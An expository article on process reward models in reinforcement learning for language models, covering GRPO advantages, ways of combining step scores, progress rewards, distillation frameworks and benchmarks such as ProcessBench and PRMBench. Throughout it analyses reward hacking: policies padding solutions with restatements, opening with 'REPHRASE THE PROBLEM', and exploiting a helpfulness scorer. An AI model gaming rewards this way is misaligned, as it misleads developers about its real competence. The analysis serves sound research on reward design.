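Training discourages the mistake most, as step scores are meant to ensure, but it also discourages the two good steps before it. If both solutions open with the same two steps, the effects on the first step cancel, but the second is still discouraged overall, because its advantage is −3.48 in the flawed solution and +2.32 in the sound one. The sound solution's steps all score the same, yet the first gets five times the advantage of the last, only because more steps follow it.

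The advantage then multiplies the direction that makes the token more likely. In DeepSeekMath's gradient, the full multiplier for a token is

$$\hat A_{i,t} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where the fraction compares how likely the reference model and the policy are to write that token. Suppose the policy had a 30% chance of starting step 3 the wrong way and a 70% chance of starting it the right way. In a toy model where training adjusts the raw scores behind those two probabilities directly, with a learning rate of 0.1, an advantage of −4.07 cuts the 30% to about 20% in one update.

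The second term pulls the policy back towards the starting model, but only weakly. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. Once the policy writes a token more often than the reference model does, the fraction is below 1 and the term lies between −0.04 and 0, which is small compared with an advantage of +2.90. Clipping didn't limit the policy in these runs either, because it starts to matter only with the second update on a batch of samples, and DeepSeekMath made one update per batch. A wrong score therefore reaches the policy almost at full strength. DeepSeekMath acknowledges that such algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward, and notes that even the human labels in PRM800K are wrong about 20% of the time.

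Other GRPO variants handle the pool differently. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, adds each step's own standardized score to the outcome advantage and does not sum over later steps. This removes the bias towards early steps, but the process term no longer penalizes a step for leading into a later error. *World Potential Model* (2026) computes the returns before standardizing them. Its returns come from estimates of task progress, and the same order would work badly with raw correctness scores. In the example above, the last step of the sound solution has a return of 0.9 against a group mean of 2.22, so its advantage would be −1.09, while the mistake in the other solution would get only −0.68.

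Pooling steps also allows much larger advantages. If a group has four solutions with one reward each, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a GRPO implementation that pooled up to 200 steps from about four agent runs and produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. One step with an unusual score can dominate such an update.

### Why step scores can speed up learning

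A reward for the final answer often gives no training signal on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Step scores still differ within such a group. *Plug-and-Play Verifier* shows algebraically that when all the solutions share the same outcome reward, subtracting the group mean removes that reward and leaves only the differences in their step scores.

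Step scores also reduce the number of samples needed to find a mistake. With only a final-answer reward, every token in the flawed solution above would get an advantage of −1 and every token in the sound one +1. Rewards for similar steps in solutions with right answers would eventually cancel the penalties on steps 4 and 5, which are harmless, but that takes many samples. A PRM can identify the mistake in step 3 the first time it appears. If the PRM scores step 3 wrongly, though, it trains the policy in the wrong direction just as quickly.

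Math-Shepherd, the PRM with Monte Carlo labels, provided early evidence that this works. Wang and colleagues used it to give a reward at the end of every step in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that learns a value function for its baseline. They compared this with PPO that used one ORM score at the end of the solution, and with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which sampled eight solutions per question and trained the policy on the correct ones. The table gives the share of test problems each policy solved with a single answer, always choosing the most likely next token.

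| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K (%) | LLaMA2-7B, MATH (%) | Mistral-7B, GSM8K (%) | Mistral-7B, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with Math-Shepherd | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

Step rewards beat the ORM in all four columns, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The smallest of these gaps could be chance, but the direction is consistent. The table doesn't include PPO with a verifiable reward, so it can't show whether step scores would beat that method. The comparison was possible because the training questions had known answers, so a rule could have checked the model's answers directly.

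The same experiment suggests that a PRM may become less trustworthy as the policy it trains improves. Wang and colleagues also used the PRM to choose among 256 solutions from the Mistral policy, before and after training. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM's pick was right 37.3% of the time before training, compared with 35.1% for majority vote. After training, the figures were 41.1% for the PRM and 42.3% for majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original PRM was no longer good enough for the improved policy. However, a 1.2-point gap on 500 problems is small, and part of the change may come from majority vote getting better, since training tends to make a policy's answers more consistent. On GSM8K the PRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0.

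DeepSeekMath also found that GRPO with step scores beat GRPO with one score per solution, in a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, put the gain from PRMs in that test at only 1–2%, which they thought raised serious doubts about using automatically labeled PRMs as rewards. Results since then have been mixed. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports higher average accuracy than GRPO and several of its variants, with solutions about a third shorter. But its step signal comes from changes in the policy's own beliefs as the policy writes a solution, and it outperformed a baseline that used a separate model to supervise the steps, so its results are stronger evidence for step-level credit than for learned PRMs.

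### Four ways to combine the scores

The return adds up the step scores, but other *aggregation rules* turn them into one number in different ways. Suppose a policy writes a solution whose five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, with the mistake in step 3. It then appends five true restatements of earlier results, which the PRM scores at 0.9 each although they don't improve the mathematics. The last column shows the effect of repairing step 3 instead, which raises its score to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

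| Rule | Original five steps | With five restatements | With step 3 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.2 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Last score | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy learns to write more steps. A single restatement adds 0.9, while repairing the mistake adds 0.7 and is much harder. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that the sum also has no upper limit, because the policy can always add another step.

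Standardizing the scores, as DeepSeekMath does, doesn't solve this. If the original solution and the padded one are in the same group, the mean of their 15 scores is 0.73, so each restatement's score is above average and becomes +0.71 when standardized. The five restatements together add 3.56 to the advantage of every step before them. As a result, the mistake in step 3 has an advantage of −3.20 in the original solution but +0.36 in the padded one, so the padded solution pushes the policy to repeat the mistake. GRPO divides each solution's update by its length, which makes the push smaller but doesn't change its sign.

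Adding restatements that score 0.9 can't lift the mean step score above 0.9, but five of them raise it by 0.13, almost as much as repairing the mistake. A policy trained on the mean can learn to surround one hard step with many easy ones, or to leave out correct steps that score below average.

When the reward is the last step's score, the policy learns to write final lines that score well. One restatement is enough to raise the reward from 0.6 to 0.9, and repairing step 3 gains nothing unless the PRM also raises its score for the final line. This rule makes more sense when the scores are forecasts, since an accurate forecast would stay at 0.6 after a restatement that changes nothing. The rule then works only if the PRM takes earlier errors into account when it scores the last line.

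When the reward is the minimum step score, the policy gains nothing by padding and can raise its reward only by repairing the worst step. Adding a step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so this rule tends to favour short solutions. *PRPO* (2026) objects that the minimum discards the information in the other scores, particularly the high ones. In the example, once step 3 is repaired, the policy must improve both of the remaining 0.6 steps to earn any more reward.

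The rule for combining step scores in training often differs from the one used to test the PRM. Wang and colleagues ranked solutions by their minimum step score in best-of-N but trained with PPO, which computes advantages from accumulated rewards. Cheng and colleagues identified this mismatch as a problem and trained on the minimum instead, while Gao and colleagues kept the sum and limited how much each step could add to it. A PRM that does well in best-of-N under the minimum may still let a policy inflate the sum.

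### Rewarding progress instead of level

A restatement scores 0.9 because the PRM judges how good the solution looks at that point, and restating a good step still looks good. Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding the change instead. They take a second model, the *prover*, and ask how often it would reach the right answer if it continued from each point in the solution. If $Q^\mu(s_{1:t})$ is the prover's chance of success after $t$ steps, the progress made by step $t$ is

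$$A^\mu_t = Q^\mu(s_{1:t}) - Q^\mu(s_{1:t-1})$$

A step that raises the prover's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 has a progress of +0.2, and one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1 has a progress of −0.4. A step that only restates earlier work barely changes the chance, so its progress is close to zero however good it looks. The policy trains on $Q^\pi(s_{1:t}) + \alpha A^\mu_t$, where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success, $A^\mu_t$ is the step's progress, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. Each step gets credit only for its own progress, not for that of later steps.

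Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it, $Q^\mu(s_{1:t})$, instead of by the change in that chance, $A^\mu_t$. The policy learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because a capable prover could still succeed from there, so the step got a high reward without making any progress. In one example, the policy is asked to count the ways of choosing 4 people from 25. It rephrases the question in capital letters, writes down the right formula and answers 104,005 instead of 12,650.

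The prover has to be a different model from the policy. If they are the same, the progress term repeats information already in the outcome reward. The policy's chance of success after a step equals its chance before the step plus the progress, and the chance before the step acts as a baseline, which drops out of the average gradient. This leaves a gradient weighted by $(1+\alpha)$ times the policy's own progress, which points in the same direction as the gradient from outcomes alone. An accurate estimate of the policy's progress might still reduce noise, as a good value function does, but it adds no information about which steps to prefer.

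The prover's strength matters too. A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so in both cases progress is close to zero for good and bad steps alike. One way to build a prover of adjustable strength is to give the policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Its chance of success is then $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. Suppose the policy would succeed 10% of the time after one possible step and 30% of the time after another:

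| Attempts given to the prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts separate the two steps best. Setlur and colleagues found the same when they used progress to guide search with a 2-billion-parameter model: a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. Their theoretical analysis adds a second condition, that the prover's ratings of steps should not differ too much from the policy's. A prover weaker than the policy can meet both conditions. In their reinforcement learning runs, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

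The first test of the idea used a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens and was rewarded only for the complete sequence. Training on that reward alone was ineffective. With exact progress rewards added, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, but only provers of moderate strength helped.

Setlur and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the prover's progress and used it to train policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH dataset. These policies were more accurate than those trained on outcomes alone, by more than 6 points according to the paper's abstract and more than 7 according to its results section, and they reached a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. They also became more likely to find a right answer at least once in up to 128 attempts, whereas DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning had improved majority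 votes but not this measure. Setlur and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. Training on outcomes discourages every step of a failed solution, while progress rewards reinforce its useful steps, so the policy keeps trying them.

These runs relied heavily on the learned scorer, with $\alpha$ set to 5 for the smaller policy and 3 for the larger. Accuracy kept improving even though the scorer stayed fixed and the policy overtook its prover within a few updates. This is better evidence than Math-Shepherd's that a policy can be optimized heavily for step rewards and still improve. However, the gains are in final-answer accuracy, and the method is not meant to reward correct steps as such. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

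Progress rewards can reinforce a false step. If the prover has a 90% chance of success before a line that squares 2 by doubling it, and nearly a 100% chance afterwards, the false line receives a progress reward of about +0.1.

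## Which training frameworks depend on step rewards, and why

Developers accept the risks of training on step scores because a check of the final answer has four shortcomings.

### What an answer check leaves unsolved

The most familiar problem is that a long solution may get only one reward. According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the report on NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, an attempt at a programming problem can run to 118,000 tokens in training, and its only reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* that this matters mainly for failed solutions, since most steps in a correct solution helped.

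A second problem is that wrong reasoning can reach a right answer. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that a solution that passes the check may contain redundant derivations or mistakes the model recovered from, and that two passing solutions to the same problem may contradict each other. Sampling more attempts helps with long solutions but not here, because the check always rewards a lucky error, such as doubling 2 instead of squaring it.

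Some tasks, such as writing a proof or making the comments on a student's homework friendlier, don't produce a final answer that a program can check. Training on them requires a person or a learned judge, though the judge could grade the whole response instead of its steps.

Long agent tasks make the length problem worse. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, one turn at a time, and the outcome may be known only after dozens of turns. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an outcome reward leaves most of those turns unsupervised. Agent tasks also suit step scoring better than mathematics does, because a turn has a clear beginning and end and usually produces evidence, such as an error message or a changed screen.

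Long solutions and long agent tasks call for feedback on individual steps or tokens, but that feedback need not come from a PRM.

### Who uses a step scorer

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven recent systems as relying on evaluators of intermediate reasoning steps, a category in which it includes PRMs. The systems are SDPO, G-OPD, REOPOLD, Nemotron-Cascade 2, OpenClaw-RL, RLSD and SRPO. Judging by the systems' own papers, only OpenClaw-RL trains on a PRM's scores, and the other six get their detailed feedback from token probabilities.

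The basic method is *on-policy distillation*. The policy writes a solution, and a second model, the teacher, reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.79. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is +0.41. Nothing in this calculation judges whether a step is true, only whether the teacher would have written it.

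Nemotron-Cascade 2 has a stage of this kind, with earlier versions of the same model as teachers. On a set of competition problems, 30 updates of distillation raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0%, while 25 updates of GRPO raised it to 91.0%. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes G-OPD (Generalized On-Policy Distillation), which compares the teacher with a reference model rather than with the policy. This gives a token reward of $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is then multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy learns to match the teacher. A larger value exaggerates the differences between the teacher and the reference model, and in some of the paper's experiments the policy outperformed its teachers.

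REOPOLD (Relaxed On-Policy Distillation) limits how much a single token can harm training. Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* that early in ordinary distillation, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages accounted for over 95% of the estimated size of the update. They set a lower bound on the advantage and, later in training, train only on tokens where the policy is uncertain.

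The other three systems don't use a separate teacher. In SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the policy makes an attempt, receives feedback, and then rates its own tokens again using that feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used either error messages from running code or a successful attempt at the same problem as feedback. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy on competitive programming, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. A language model's critique could also serve as feedback, which would add a learned judge to training, but these experiments didn't need one.

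Self-distillation can deteriorate over longer runs. On five science and tool-use tasks, Li and colleagues found that SDPO led GRPO 64.8% to 61.8% after one hour of training but trailed it 71.1% to 74.0% after ten. Their method, SRPO (Sample-Routed Policy Optimization), uses GRPO for correct attempts and SDPO for failed ones, and reached 77.4%.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, studied a version in which the teacher sees a reference solution. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then fell, and the policy began to cite a "reference solution" it had not been given. In their alternative, RLSD, the answer check alone determines whether each token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher's probabilities determine only the size of the change. A misleading teacher can still put too much weight on the wrong token, but it can't turn a penalty into a reward.

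| Framework | Source of step-level or token-level feedback | Role of the answer check or tests | Learned step scorer in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | The policy's own token probabilities after it sees feedback | Identifies successful attempts or supplies error messages | No |
| G-OPD | A teacher's token probabilities, compared with a reference model's | None during distillation | No |
| REOPOLD | A teacher's token probabilities, limited and filtered | None during distillation | No |
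| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Earlier versions' token probabilities, in one stage | Sets the reward in several other stages | No |
| OpenClaw-RL | A PRM's vote on each turn, and token probabilities after a hint | Adds to the votes where a check exists | Yes |
| RLSD | The policy's own token probabilities after it sees extra information | Sets the direction of every update | No |
| SRPO | As in SDPO, for failed attempts only | Sorts the attempts and rewards the correct ones | No |

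The list is therefore good evidence that developers want finer feedback than one reward per solution, but weak evidence that they depend on PRMs. A PRM also fails differently from a teacher. In ordinary distillation, the average of $A_t$ over the policy's own tokens can't exceed zero and reaches zero only when the policy matches the teacher. The policy can't gain by finding strange text that the teacher overrates, because the advantage turns negative once the policy produces that text more often than the teacher would. With a PRM there is no such limit, because text that scores 0.99 keeps that score however often the policy writes it.

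Distillation can still do harm, since even a teacher that is much better at mathematics can evidently give poor feedback on another model's tokens. Ko and colleagues took a policy that averaged 44.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and trained it with a teacher that averaged 64.5%. Ordinary distillation lowered the policy's average to 35.1%, while REOPOLD raised it to 47.0%.

### How OpenClaw-RL combines outcomes and votes

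OpenClaw-RL trains personal assistants that learn from their users, as well as agents that use a command line, a graphical interface, a code repository or other tools. After each turn, its PRM scores the agent's action +1, 0 or −1, based on the action and what happened next. This is better evidence than a PRM for mathematics has, since that usually has only the written solution.

When a task has a checkable outcome $o$, the reward for turn $t$ is the outcome plus the average of $m$ votes on that turn:

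$$R_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_{t,i}$$

Wang and colleagues took this sum from RLAnything, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. They use three votes per turn for graphical interfaces and one elsewhere. They compute advantages by standardizing rewards across all turns with the same number, so the third turn of one run is compared with the third turns of other runs of the same task. This is simple, but two agents may be doing quite different things by their third turn.

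Suppose four agents attempt a task, only A succeeds, success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the PRM votes once on each third turn:

| Agent | Outcome | Vote on turn 3 | Combined reward | Advantage with votes | Advantage from outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.35 | +1.73 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.96 | −0.58 |

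If Agent B's third turn was good and B failed later, the PRM's vote prevents an undeserved penalty for a useful action. But if the PRM was wrong, the policy learns a bad action that the outcome alone would have discouraged. The outcome can't outweigh the PRM's vote on a single turn, because with this scoring a turn with a vote of +1 in a failed run earns 1, while a turn with a vote of −1 in a successful run earns 0.

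The measured benefit is modest. Wang and colleagues compared the combined reward with the outcome reward alone. For an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, was 0.25 with the votes and 0.19 without them, a difference of about two problems. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, the figures were 0.33 and 0.31, on tasks from its training set. The PRMs were general-purpose models of about the same size as the policies, so the gain did not require a much stronger model. But final success rates don't show whether the votes stayed accurate as the policies changed.

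The PRM can also write a hint when a user's reply or a tool's output suggests a correction. The system then computes how likely each token would have been given the hint and uses those probabilities for distillation. Combining this distillation with GRPO beat training on both the outcome alone and the outcome plus votes, so OpenClaw-RL's best results also came from token probabilities. The PRM still selected which turns received hints and wrote those hints.

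Personal assistants depend more heavily on the PRM because their tasks have no outcome check. The policy writes only one response to each message, so there is no group to compare it with and the vote serves as the advantage. In tests with three simulated users, the assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences from votes and hints together, 14.1 from votes alone and 29.7 from hints alone. The preferences were for things like avoiding bold text, writing at least 100 tokens, and including phrases such as "well done!", all of which an assistant could do while still getting the homework wrong.

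### The case against step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes its three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. An agent's turns have clear limits, but a chain of thought doesn't, and under rules such as the sum or the mean, splitting one line into two changes the reward.
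- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, as the errors in automatic labels show.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping up with the policy means retraining the scorer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the third problem, reward hacking, with a different kind of scorer, a model that graded helpfulness. The policy could earn high scores while getting worse at complex reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek used only rules that checked accuracy and format. That run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, which is plenty of time for a policy to learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

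"Inevitably" is too strong as a general claim. The policies that Setlur and colleagues trained on progress rewards kept improving, though these models were much smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The largest had 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero had about 660 billion and trained on a far larger scale. Judging steps has also become easier since early 2025, at least on benchmarks, as PRMs got better at locating errors, but defining a step is still difficult.

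The best practical argument against step rewards is that models have been trained successfully without them. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) cites the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi 1.5 as evidence that answer checks alone can produce long chains of reasoning and improve generalization. Their success shows that models can learn from long solutions even when rewards are sparse. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) calls verifiable rewards one of the dominant techniques in the later stages of training.

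There is also a theoretical argument. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes needs only moderately more data than learning from step labels. In their model, each of a solution's $H$ steps has a true reward, and an outcome label gives only the sum. A learner can still build a step scorer $\hat r$ by choosing step rewards whose sums best match the labels. With high probability, its error in valuing a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

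$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labeled solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate scorers and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage term $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes any step more often than $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that generated the labeled solutions.

This is surprising because errors can cancel in a sum. A scorer could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3, and still match the total. But suppose two routes lead into the same situation and two lead out of it. To get all four totals right, the scorer must make the same error on both routes in and the opposite error on both routes out. These errors don't change which route looks better, so they don't mislead the policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical advantage of process supervision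 probably comes from limits in the algorithms rather than from information missing in the outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidate scorers, that the labeled solutions cover the steps a new policy will take, and that the future depends only on the present situation. The last two are hard to satisfy together for language models, because the present situation is all the text written so far, and two different sequences of steps never lead to the same text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the token level, covering the steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about 3,300 times as likely to produce the whole solution, and the data requirement grows in proportion to that ratio. Step labels face the same problem in the worst case, so the two kinds of supervision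 remain comparable, but both guarantees are weak.

The assumption about sums matters more when wrong reasoning reaches a right answer. In the solution that squares 2 by doubling it, three of the four lines are correct, so the step rewards would add up to 3 out of 4, but an answer check gives it full marks. The theorem is about recovering step rewards from totals that include a penalty for the bad line, and an answer check never provides such a total. The theorem therefore weakens the case for using step labels to fix sparse rewards, but not the case for using them to fix bad reasoning.

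Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding steps by the *change* in a policy's expected success leads to the same best policy as the true reward, while using the *level* of expected success can lead to a worse one. The second result agrees with what Setlur and colleagues saw when their policy learned to open every solution by rephrasing the problem.

### What published recipes do in 2026

Nemotron-Cascade 2 shows that a developer can train a model on many kinds of task without a step scorer. Rules check its instruction-following, and tests grade its programs. Learned judges grade whole responses for conversation, questions about long documents and some code repairs. For competitive programming, the team chose a strict pass-or-fail reward to avoid reward hacking.

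The team deals with sparse rewards mainly by choosing problems and sampling more. In several stages it drops problems the policy always solves, and in some it also drops all or most of those the policy never solves. It samples 16 attempts per problem in most stages and 64 for some software tasks. On a problem the policy solves 1% of the time, 16 attempts give a 15% chance of at least one success, and 64 give a 47% chance. Extra sampling takes more computing time, but it doesn't add a learned scorer for the policy to exploit. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using repeated rounds of writing, checking and revising at test time.

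One recipe can't represent the whole field, and the companies with the strongest models publish much less about their rewards. But the other distillation methods in the table follow a similar pattern. Where they use an answer check, it determines what counts as success, and token probabilities provide finer-grained feedback. Learned step scorers are easier to find in agent training, including OpenClaw-RL and the GRPO variants for graphical interfaces and other long tasks. For proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2 trains against a learned judge because checking a final answer can't establish that a proof is correct. PRIME is a compromise that derives step rewards from answer labels.

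### What a framework assumes when it trains on a PRM

Shihab and colleagues argue that a process reward model's scores must stay trustworthy as the policy changes during training, so agreement with labels on naturally occurring solutions is not enough. They test part of this requirement by editing solutions without changing their correctness, and find that the edits can change the scores.

The assumption can be stated exactly. Let $q(y)$ be 1 if solution $y$ is sound and 0 if it isn't, and let $R(y)$ be its score. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each solution by $e^{\eta R(y)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a small update, the share of sound solutions changes at the rate

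$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] = \text{Cov}_{\pi}(R, q)$$

where the covariance is positive if sound solutions score higher on average than unsound ones. The policy improves only while it is positive. A framework that trains on a PRM therefore assumes that the covariance stays positive for every policy that training passes through. A test on ordinary solutions measures it for only one policy, the one that wrote them.

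A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 60% of a starting policy's solutions are sound and score 0.9. Another 39.9% contain ordinary mistakes and score 0.2. The remaining 0.1% contain a kind of false step that the PRM likes, and they score 0.99. Training has a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty gives each solution a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$, which leads to these results:

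| Policy | Average score | Sound solutions (%) | Solutions the PRM judges correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.62 | 60.0 | 99.9 |
| Best policy for $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.90 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Best policy for $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.90 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Best policy for $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.91 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Best policy for $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.98 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04 and OpenClaw-RL to 0.01, but both standardize their rewards and neither trains all the way to the optimum, so the table does not predict results for either. Every row uses the same PRM, which makes a mediocre policy excellent when the penalty is strong but ruins it when the penalty is weak, while the average score keeps rising. A test on 1,000 of the starting policy's solutions would contain, on average, one example of the false step that causes this failure.

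## How step scorers are tested before training

Most tests of a PRM use solutions from models that never trained against it, so they measure how well it catches ordinary mistakes. In newer stress tests, researchers edit the solutions and check whether the PRM's scores still track correctness.

### ProcessBench: finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open-weight language models wrote to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. Each label required three annotators to agree. The team discarded a solution if no three of five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the candidates and probably many of the hardest.

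One problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 with $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$ and arrives at $\cos 28^\circ$. The identity is missing a minus sign, and the right answer is 152. A PRM gets credit only if its first low score falls on the line with the false identity.

Steps after the first error don't count, because it is debatable whether they are correct. If a line wrongly gives $x = 2$, the algebra below it may be valid but use the wrong number. PRM800K also leaves these steps unlabeled.

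If $a$ is the share of errors a scorer locates and $b$ the share of sound solutions it accepts, its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

On the GSM8K problems, Math-Shepherd locates 32.4% of errors and accepts 91.7% of sound solutions. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two shares, is 47.9, well below their ordinary average of 62, because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. But F1 weights the two shares equally. A PRM that locates 50% of errors and accepts 90% of sound solutions gets 64.3, and so does one that locates 90% and accepts 50%, though the first misses five times as many errors. That difference matters greatly in training, where approving a false step reinforces it. On the MATH problems, *PRISM*, a training method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), raised the share of errors a PRM located from 67.0% to 72.6% but lowered the share of sound solutions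 it accepted from 91.1% to 82.0%, while F1 barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0.

F1 also doesn't reflect how far a score is from the threshold that turns it into a verdict. Researchers often tune this threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose it for two PRMs by maximizing F1 on the GSM8K problems, and *LSR-Ben* (2026) picks a separate one for each subject. A PRM could score correct steps anywhere from 0.5 to 1 according to how confident they sound and still get a perfect F1, but a policy trained on those scores would learn to sound confident.

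The annotators' labels also show that a right final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. On the hardest problems, a reward for the final answer would have reinforced a flawed solution about half the time it was given. The solutions came from 2024 models, and newer models may do better.

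Newer models do better at finding errors. *OPV* (2025) reports that most long-reasoning models exceed 90% F1 at the easier task of telling whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error at all. It attributes these scores to the solutions coming from models that don't reason at length and make more elementary mistakes. Progress looks slower among dedicated PRMs. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2025, still had the best overall F1.

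### PRMBench: planted errors of nine kinds

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses planted errors instead of collected ones. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular flaw, such as a redundant step, a circular argument, a theorem used where it doesn't apply, a missing condition, or a confident false claim. One of the nine categories contains only different correct solutions to the same problem. The set has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes.

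Here a scorer has to judge every step, including those after the first error. Its overall score combines an F1 for detecting wrong steps with an F1 for recognizing right ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes it as the plain average of the two. Random guessing gets 50.

| Scorer | ProcessBench, average F1 | PRMBench, overall | PRMBench, redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 31.5 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
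| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 65.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 61.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | 68.8 | 65.6 |
| People | – | 83.8 | 80.2 |

The last column matters most for training. Both Qwen PRMs perform at chance on redundant steps, although they are good at finding ordinary errors. Their scores are right in a sense, since their training labels were about correctness and a redundant step is usually correct. But a policy trained on these scores can then earn a high score for steps that add nothing to the solution.

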